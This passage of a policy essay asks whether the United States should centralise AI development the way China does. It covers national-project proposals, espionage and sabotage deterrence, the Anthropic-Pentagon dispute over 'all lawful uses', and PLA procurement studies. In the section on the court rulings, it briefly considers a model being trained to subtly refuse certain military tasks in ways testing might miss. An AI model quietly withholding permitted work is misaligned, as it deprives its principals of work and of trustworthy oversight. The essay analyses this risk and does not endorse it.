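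An American official would make the same kind of mistake by crediting DeepSeek's success to the state fund that bought into it afterwards.

States also copy each other for reasons that have little to do with survival. Kuo's *Following the Leader* examines military alliances from 1815 to 2003 and argues that most countries ignored their own security interests and adopted whatever type of alliance the leading power favoured, because doing so made them look like credible partners. Huang and Kang's *State Formation through Emulation* similarly argues that in early East Asia, Korea, Japan and Vietnam built states on Chinese lines although the region had no regular existential threats. If prestige can make states alike, their similarity is poor evidence that competition required it. A government could adopt Chinese-style industrial policy because it is in fashion and later call it a necessity.

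### The capacity to adopt

Some countries cannot copy their rivals even when they want to. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on whether states have the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can absorb the changes in recruitment, training and operations. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but comparatively little reorganisation. Carrier warfare requires a lot of both, which helps explain why so few navies have mastered it.

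Suicide bombing costs little money but is hard for an established organisation to adopt, and Horowitz uses it to show that past success can make change harder. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long experience with other methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. By the same reasoning, state direction of AI could be especially hard to introduce in the United States, where private laboratories have produced the best models in the world.

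The first two presidents of Brazil's republic, founded in 1889, were soldiers who knew how inadequate the army was. But civilians distrusted the military and the national government was weak, so state governments were able to block compulsory military service. The United States is also a federation, and its courts and state governments can obstruct the federal government in much the same way.

Some realists have revised the theory to account for such cases. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, concedes that states do not always copy the leading powers promptly or uniformly, and explains the variation by how well each state can extract resources from its society. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, call domestic politics an imperfect "transmission belt" between outside pressure and government policy. In Dall'Agnol's summary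 of this version, a strong state under serious threat is likely to emulate leading powers, a weak state under the same threat will struggle to do so, and a strong state facing little threat is more likely to innovate.

Russia's record supports the revision. Its army performed disastrously in the Chechen war of 1994–96, yet Russia did not thoroughly reform it until 2008. Dall'Agnol argues that successful reform required three conditions at once: a threat to the nuclear balance, a state able to mobilise resources, and a visible military failure.

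The United States is a strong state with a serious rival, so the revised theory predicts that it is more likely to emulate China. But the theory predicts what governments tend to do, not what they need to do. A tendency with this many conditions can explain why armies came to resemble one another over a century, but it can't establish that a government must adopt a particular institution this year.

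### Weapons and constitutions

States may also face strong pressure to copy a rival's weapons without facing similar pressure to copy its political system. Waltz deliberately left the distinction between democratic and authoritarian states out of his theory. One of his examples of a state conforming to international practice is Soviet Russia, whose leaders at first scorned ordinary diplomacy. They soon found that they needed partners, and by 1922 they were attending conferences and signing treaties as other states did, while remaining communists at home. The South American republics likewise copied an empire's army but remained republics.

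Foreign pressure changes a state's form of government only if the state needs a capability that depends on a particular resource, and only one kind of government can supply that resource. Prussia came close to meeting the last condition, because it had little to tax and needed a large bureaucracy to collect what there was. England did not, because it could pay for its navy from trade and keep its Parliament.

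Frontier AI needs chips, electricity, researchers and a great deal of money. The American government doesn't currently have to extract that money, because private companies are spending it voluntarily. That could change if training a leading model cost more than investors would risk, or if nobody could build the necessary power lines without new compulsory powers. Tilly's argument would then apply much more strongly to the United States, though the government might still respond with a tax or planning law that was not copied from China.

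The separation between military and political institutions can also break down after the copying. Körner came to Chile to train soldiers, but in 1891 he helped the forces of Congress win a civil war against President José Manuel Balmaceda, and the victors gave him great freedom to remodel the army. According to Far Outliers' extract, civilian governments introduced the reforms in all three countries, and the reforms weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run.

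Tilly had a similar worry about newer states that obtained their armies from abroad. European rulers had to bargain with the people who paid for their wars, which put limits on the soldiers. An army supplied from outside has not been through that bargaining, and it can easily overshadow the rest of the state. The political scientist Harold Lasswell feared that rivalry could even produce a garrison state, in which specialists in violence rule a society organised around permanent military competition.

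## Would central state direction produce better AI than private laboratories?

Rivalry with China is a reason for the United States to centralise its AI programme only if central direction would produce better models, or produce them sooner. Several American proposals are based on that assumption. Most are named after the Manhattan Project, but they range from a guarded national laboratory to large federal contracts with existing companies. The more ambitious ones would put a single laboratory under federal command, and so go further than China has. Private companies train most of China's leading models and compete fiercely with one another.

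### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for central state direction in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, and suggested that the laboratories might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

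In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. It was the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for deliveries. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, told Axios (2025) that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite its name, the programme would have left the research to private companies.

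Congress was busy with a budget bill when the commissioners began promoting the plan in early 2025. The Energy Department repeatedly likened AI to the Manhattan Project, but as of December 2026 the leading laboratories are still separate private companies. There is no sign that the merger Aschenbrenner expected is starting, though his deadline has not passed.

In Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyere of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that the AI contest is more like a fight than a race because size matters more than speed. They say Beijing subsidises its companies to help them win on price, protects their home market and encourages them to consolidate, with the aim of making the rest of the world depend on cheap Chinese AI. They credit state control with much of this success, but they don't ask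 for a state-run American laboratory. They want Washington to defend the American market from China and embrace open source. A secret national project would do little for either aim, since nobody outside it could build on its models. Their examples of Chinese success also include private companies, such as ByteDance and the drone maker DJI, so they don't establish how much the state contributed.

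The case for a national project rests on four expected benefits: pooled compute, protection from spies, faster construction and unity of purpose. A government could pursue any one of them without the others.

### Pooled compute

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring the largest training runs forward by about two years. At the peak of the Apollo programme, the United States spent about 0.8% of its national income on NASA, which would be $244 billion a year today. The estimate assumes that a project spends that much each year for three years, puts 80% of it into hardware, and gets 30% more computing per dollar every year. Running all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, in a fast low-precision number format, would then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, several thousand times as many as the roughly 2.1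 × 10²⁵ used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A second method, which adds up the chips American companies were already on course to buy, gives about 3 × 10²⁹, which is of the same order of magnitude.

Berg and Ho also estimate that combining the country's AI compute, without any extra money, would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. Compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so the gain equals roughly one year of growth.

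Private spending has since made the argument about money out of date. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to figures Chan gave Congress. That is more than two and a half times the Apollo-sized budget, although some of it pays for things other than frontier AI. The main thing Washington could still do is concentrate resources.

Concentrating American compute would matter most if China pooled its own first. Even then, the United States could stay ahead for now without doing the same. It has about seven times as much compute as China, and on Berg and Ho's figures the largest American project controls a fifth to a quarter of the American total. That project would therefore have about 1.4 to 1.75 times as much compute as all of China's laboratories combined, though this margin could disappear if China's chip production catches up.

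The year gained by pooling is also a one-time benefit, because a country can only merge its laboratories once. Berg and Ho warn that more chips do not shorten every stage. Researchers need to run a series of smaller experiments before they risk a huge training run, and each experiment must wait for the previous one's results. A war over Taiwan, one of the events most likely to bring about a national project, would also interrupt the supply of chips. China might respond to an American merger with one of its own, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out, and could be better at it.

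Pooling would also reduce the number of independent research bets. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard (2026), a former member of a frontier laboratory's technical staff, writes that nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model and that a depressing amount of any laboratory's success comes down to luck. OpenAI bet early on models that reason before they answer, and Hallard thinks the bet still showed in its mathematics and science scores years later. When several laboratories make different bets, at least one bet is more likely to be right.

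Adam Thierer makes the general version of this argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets are a process for discovering which ideas work, and that nationalisation would replace that process with political decisions. A national project could run rival teams, but one director would decide which of them got compute. With private laboratories, a researcher whose idea one company rejects can take it to another company or start a new one.

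### Spies and saboteurs

Espionage is the most serious argument for a national project, because theft could erase an American lead of any size. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and former intelligence operators. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. One researcher told them that colleagues had a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, since Chinese spies were probably watching everything it did. American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's research than the American government does.

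Interviewees thought it quite possible that Chinese spies would notice an American laboratory getting close to superintelligence and steal what they needed to reproduce it. The spies would then quietly sabotage the laboratory's remaining work while Chinese companies finished building superintelligence themselves. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could resist an intelligence service that made stealing its models the top priority. He thinks security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure facilities and limits on researchers' freedom to leave.

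Much of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and the claim about every laboratory is a judgement outsiders can't check. Harris and Harris also say most laboratories have improved their security somewhat since 2024. But they cite public cases too, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. China's intelligence services are very likely trying to steal such secrets as well.

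Their investigation also shows why a national project would be slow to solve the problem. American data centres depend on key components from Chinese manufacturers, so a project that used the existing supply chain could bring Chinese surveillance devices into its own facilities. Moving that production to the United States would take years. A large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, so strict vetting would remove some of the people who make the laboratories valuable.

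Forethought expects a single national project to be better protected against theft than any one company, but also to provoke stronger and earlier attacks, and is unsure which effect would be larger. It also notes that the government could supply or require strong security at several laboratories. Even Harris and Harris recommend steps that Washington could take without a national project. The threat of theft is therefore a good reason for the government to help guard the laboratories, but a much weaker reason for it to direct their research.

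Secrecy would not protect a project from a rival that decided to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether or not the rival could control what it built. They might secretly disrupt its training runs or destroy its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, Dan Hendrycks applies the idea to an American "AI Manhattan Project". He writes that rivals could easily find and target its data centres, and that protecting them would take time and money at the expense of American competitiveness in AI.

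Readers of Hendrycks's post raised doubts about relying on threats of sabotage. They argued that a government could put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks, that cyberattacks seldom disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that the United States has dozens of large data-centre sites. Beijing also might not know whether a particular machine was close to superintelligence or still behind ChatGPT. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while countries can see each other's projects clearly and have the means to disrupt them.

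Private ownership does not remove the danger of sabotage, since a company close to superintelligence would frighten Beijing too. But a national project makes its aim public, and if it gathers its compute in one place, an attacker needs to hit fewer targets. A country might accept this risk if it already expects an attack, but if it hopes to avoid one, it has a strong reason not to announce a race for superintelligence in an act of Congress.

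### Power and construction

Faster construction is the most convincing of the four benefits, because China's advantage is clearest in electricity and the US government already has relevant powers there. Berg and Ho calculate that their imagined project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts normally take about five years to build. But developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first, could give the project priority. Berg and Ho estimate that the generating plant would cost only about $8 billion.

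The government could do all of this without running a laboratory. It could use the same powers to connect several competing companies to the grid, and the commission's DX rating could likewise support several companies. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* suggests that Army Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centres and energy projects in short surges. It also argues that AI needs a large network of firms more than secluded scientists.

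Buchanan and Collins, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, see reason to think the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits, and they blame politics for some of the energy shortage. A law that President Trump signed in July 2025, together with executive actions, gutted important parts of the Biden administration's plans for more energy, including transmission projects. A government with more authority over construction could build faster, but it could also cancel more projects after each election. China's planners face much less of that risk, which is one reason their methods might not work in the United States.

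### Unity of purpose

Aschenbrenner's last argument is partly about safety. Competing companies may feel unable to delay a dangerous model because a competitor would release one first, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on making its systems safe. He also thinks that company executives should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that only a government has a suitable chain of command. This concern about command could justify state control even if it slowed the programme down, so it doesn't show that a state project would win.

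Forethought agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western laboratories, but doubts the reduction would be large. Regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition sometimes pushes them to publish safety research or examine each other's models. A publicly funded project to beat China might also be politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment.

The main drawback of central direction is that the people who know how to build frontier models might not cooperate. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but have never written it down. Hallard points out that a government can seize chips, data and even a model, but not this knowledge. Even if it appoints a new chief executive, it can't make a researcher work 80 hours a week. Many of the best researchers are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor whenever they like.

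To show how coercion might fail, Hallard imagines the government forcing a laboratory to retrain a model in a way that its staff oppose:

1. The staff deliver the model, but take twice as long as usual. They work fewer late nights and write more paperwork to protect themselves.
2. Three or four senior researchers leave within about a month. Their teams have to reorganise, which slows work across the company.
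3. Investors begin to worry about political interference. The laboratory struggles to raise money and to pay for the compute it has already promised to buy.
4. The government steps in with loan guarantees, and in return demands board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff.
5. Customers move to better products, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

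The scenario is invented, as Hallard says, so it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is. Real events support some of its steps. Senior OpenAI employees left over safety disagreements and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, when Hallard wrote in early 2026, had still not caught back up with the leading American laboratories. This suggests that gathering talent and compute in one organisation is not enough.

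The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion in a March 2026 column for *The Free Press*, summarised in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He argued that governments have usually failed to scale advanced software projects and would struggle to match top AI researchers' pay. Even in China, where the state plays a far larger role, private companies built the strongest models. In his own post on the column, Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen recommends combining private development with prudent military procurement.

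Contracts of the kind the commission proposed would avoid some of these problems, since researchers would keep their employers and salaries. But the contracts would make procurement central to AI research. Officials would find it much harder to predict which laboratory will be ahead in six months than to check a laboratory's test scores, audit records and willingness to accept their terms. Hallard fears that companies would start working towards whatever officials can measure, as defence contractors already do, and that contracts would go to firms with friends in Congress. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was at first with the atomic bomb.

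Groups with very different interests oppose concentration. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies that would lose a great deal from nationalisation, warns that copying Beijing's structure would mean surrendering the race. The AI Now Institute, which has no such stake and persistently criticises the same companies, also argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive.

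Automation could undermine much of this case. By February 2025, insiders were telling Harris and Harris that AI wrote as much as half of their laboratory's code. Hallard recognises that a laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one with 15 executives and mostly automated research looks much more like an ordinary defence contractor. If the government waits, it may be able to take control without driving away the researchers it needs. The objection that staff would leave is therefore strong today but will probably weaken as AI approaches the point at which Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in. Hallard says that even people inside the laboratories don't know whether the last few dozen researchers will ever become replaceable.

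### An engineering state and a lawyerly society

In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang calls China an engineering state, which can concentrate resources on enormous physical projects, and the United States a lawyerly society, which encourages individual initiative. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. But American entrepreneurs trust lawyers to protect their inventions and future wealth, and the United States has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, whereas China has none.

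Wang used to expect the engineering state to win in the long run, but by November 2026 the chip shortage and Beijing's treatment of its own companies had changed his mind. He now thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the leading American ones. Chinese laboratories also operate in an economy with high unemployment and weak consumption.

This change of mind is only partly evidence against state direction. American export controls explain much of the chip shortage, and would have hurt a market economy in China's position as well. But the pressure to buy domestic chips and the founders' fear of the Party are drawbacks of the governance model itself. Wang also cites share prices, which rose about 10% in the United States in 2026 and fell 12% in China, but share prices depend on too many other things to be strong evidence about AI. He still thinks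 the engineering state can ensure that every data centre has electricity, which the United States has not managed.

### Do democracies innovate more?

Cross-country studies offer a broader test because they compare many governments over long periods. Their results are less favorable to either side than rhetoric about the AI race suggests.

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) studied 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies on average, but they also tend to be richer, which could explain the difference. The study therefore compared changes in innovation in countries that became more democratic with changes over the same years in countries that did not. It measured innovation by the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, and how original they were. It found no direct positive effect of democracy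 on any of the three.

In *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, Knutsen (2015) reached a result more favourable to democracy using a different measure. He used growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional workers and capital do not explain, as a sign of technological change. He found that democracy goes with faster technological change across a large panel of countries over many decades. His explanation is that dictators restrict civil liberties to stay in power, which also restricts the flow of ideas.

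Both results can be right, because patents and productivity measure different things. A country can use new technology well without inventing it, and many useful methods never become patents. Both measures are also imperfect, because patent counts depend on each country's patent law and incentives, and productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to technology, such as better management or a shift from farming to industry.

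Neither study examines AI or a race between two technological leaders, and most of the countries in such samples are far from the frontier of any technology. Both studies also compare political systems, whereas a democracy can centralise research without becoming an autocracy. The studies don't support the idea that authoritarian government speeds up innovation. But Gao and colleagues' result should also make Americans cautious about assuming that a free society will out-invent China simply because it is free.

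### Public ownership for other reasons

Some Americans want the state to own AI laboratories for reasons unrelated to matching China. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into public institutions if investors lose faith in them. National laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight. Local or regional bodies would run the computing infrastructure like electricity or water utilities. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

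The condition is far from met, at least for Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. But the proposal shows how much public ownership can differ from China's model. Schneier and Sanders want open and transparent models that respond to the public, while Beijing leaves most ownership in private hands and insists on political control over models' output. They would also pay researchers at civil service rates and let anyone who objected leave. Hallard or Cowen would see that as a quick way to lose the lead in AI. Schneier and Sanders can accept that risk more easily because they regard the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as fanciful and would rather spend public money on making AI useful.

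## Must a government be able to compel AI companies to serve its military?

A government that leaves AI to private companies has to buy it from them, and they can refuse to sell. Some Americans see this as a weakness, because they believe Chinese companies cannot refuse their own military. If China's military uses the best Chinese models but the American military can't use the best American ones, they say, the United States could lead the world in AI and still lose its military advantage. They conclude that Washington needs the same power over its AI companies that Beijing has.

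In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance imagery, and the company withdrew its bid to renew the contract, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* soon after resigning in 2021 that the United States had in effect already lost the AI contest with China. He blamed slow bureaucracy, long debates over ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, and said that Chinese companies had to work with their government.

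Five years later, American laboratories still lead, and Google has voluntarily returned to defence work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would deploy Google's Gemini models. But within weeks, a different company made Chaillan's worry urgent again.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude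 and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the last two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

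Two incidents soured the talks. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December, Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States outraged Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him that month that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He took this to mean that a vendor wanted a place in the chain of command. The district court described the same remark as an offer to allow exceptions.

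The second incident followed the American raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) cites a senior official who said an Anthropic executive had asked the software firm Palantir whether Claude was used in the raid, and that the way the executive asked implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

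On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, describes the order as part of a broader push to outpace China, in which the Pentagon considered imperfectly aligned AI a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as too important to do without.

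Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI then announced its own Pentagon deal.

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. Later that month, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that Claude had remained in use in the war with Iran.

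### What each legal power permits

The government had four legal powers available, and only the Defense Production Act could have made Anthropic work for the military.

| Power | What it allows | Main limits | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Choosing suppliers, setting terms and ending contracts | The government may not use it to punish speech | Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another vendor |
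| Defense Production Act (1950) | Making a company accept defence orders and fill them first | It may not cover new terms of use or a retrained model | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Section 3252 of the defence code | Excluding a supplier from national security systems | It concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A judge set the designation aside in August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) | Excluding a supplier from an agency's supply chain | The agency must give notice, though it can act first in urgent cases | An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September |

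In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford explains the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a claim that Claude was essential enough to national defence for the government to compel its production. The act clearly covers products that a company already sells, but it is less clear whether the government could use it to remove Anthropic's conditions. The regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, but no court has had to decide this.

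Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The section covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before using it, the defence secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The section does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or stop contractors from buying its products for unrelated work, so Hegseth's announcement went well beyond it.

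The 2018 act is broader because its definition refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and includes the word "manipulate". Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, found only one earlier public use of the act, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and no earlier public use of section 3252.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in California, who temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the possible financial harm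 to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied the company a hearing and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. But the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 act. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), so both rulings could stand.

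The judges still disagreed about whether Anthropic could endanger a military operation. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. According to the evidence before Lin, a model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version before using it. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training.

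Both points are correct, but they concern different dangers. Anthropic could not switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but it could train the next model to refuse certain tasks. Testing would probably catch an obvious refusal, though a subtle one might get through. The same is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than other models. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic.

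The courts also read the motive differently. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term, and held that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Michael's friendly email of March 4 supports Lin's reading, since an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic is unlikely to have been close to signing a contract with the company.

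On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 act still stands. The administration has not been united. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

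### Who decides what is lawful?

The Pentagon argues that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but did not elect Anthropic. On this view, a company that sells to the military may object to a policy as any citizen may, but it should not be able to forbid what Congress has left legal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical argument that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses. The appeals court took a similar view. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as writing that in "our Republic" the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks.

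Many of Anthropic's defenders accept much of this. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the principle "entirely defensible" in a comment reproduced in *Anthropic and the DoW*. He objected to the remedy, because the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and said why, but instead tried to destroy the company's business. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier, so an orderly switch was possible.

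Critics mainly object that the government applied a designation meant for foreign enemies to an American company. Duffy points out that no Chinese AI company had received the designation when Anthropic did. A defence contractor therefore took a greater regulatory risk by using Claude than by using a Chinese open-weight model. She also argues that American technology companies attract customers partly because they are trusted to be independent of their government, and that the Pentagon's behaviour undermines that trust. Rosen adds that allies such as Britain, whose defence ministry gets Anthropic's models through Palantir, now have to ask whether Washington could make them remove a system they depend on.

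These harms are plausible but hard to measure. Anthropic told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but its record share offering went ahead in November. The offering doesn't prove the measures were harmless, because Lin had blocked part of them within a month.

"Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Rosen notes that the main American rule on testing autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal Pentagon policy and not a statute, so the department that wants to use the weapon also writes the rule. The law on AI surveillance has gaps too. Both Rosen and Duffy conclude that such limits should come from public law rather than a company's terms of service, and Duffy wants Congress to act. Such a law would address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and Anthropic's complaint about outdated law, but Congress would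 have to agree on the limits.

The OpenAI deal makes it less clear what the Pentagon was defending. OpenAI accepted "any lawful purposes" but says it also secured limits on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. If its account is right, the Pentagon gave a competitor much of what Anthropic had asked for. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot check. Duffy adds that OpenAI's only real way to enforce the limits is to walk away, an option Anthropic thought it had too.

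### What Chinese companies do for their army

Advocates of compulsion assume that China gains an advantage by conscripting its AI companies. The duty to assist in China's National Intelligence Law is some evidence of conscription, but procurement records from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) show something closer to an ordinary market.

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state arms makers to produce civilian goods. The present policy of military-civil fusion dates from 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence plans. It also brings civilian companies into military work, partly because the state-owned arms conglomerates have struggled with AI.

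In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Georgetown University researchers McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutes did. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

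The companies had good commercial reasons to bid. Military work can pay better than civilian sales, and a successful public contract can lead to more lucrative private ones. The Decoder also mentions subsidies and tax incentives for firms that adapt civilian products. These incentives do not show that a company was free to refuse, but a government that relied mainly on orders would need them less.

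The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon alone was worth up to $200 million. The Chinese total leaves out classified contracts, so the comparison understates the PLA's spending relative to the Pentagon's, but it does show that the PLA's unclassified AI projects are mostly small.

A second Georgetown study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from the PLA over the same two years. The PLA asked for software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, and tools for making deepfakes. It often wanted results in three to six months. The researchers interpret the short deadlines and small budgets as a sign of experimentation,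 and found no requests for major weapons systems.

This evidence is consistent with the Cairo Review's statement that nothing shows Chinese AI laboratories to be deeply involved in military work, because the two sources are about different companies. The Georgetown researchers counted anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including robots, logistics software and virtual reality. A firm that sells the army a camera system counts as an AI supplier even if it has never trained a frontier model. So thousands of civilian suppliers can be competing for PLA contracts while DeepSeek and Moonshot do little or nothing for the army.

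The Georgetown data cannot rule out secret military work by a frontier laboratory. Award notices list only the companies that accepted work, so they don't show how often Chinese companies decline or what happens to those that do. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found. The Cairo Review reports no public evidence of military work by the laboratories, which is consistent with their doing none or doing it in secret.

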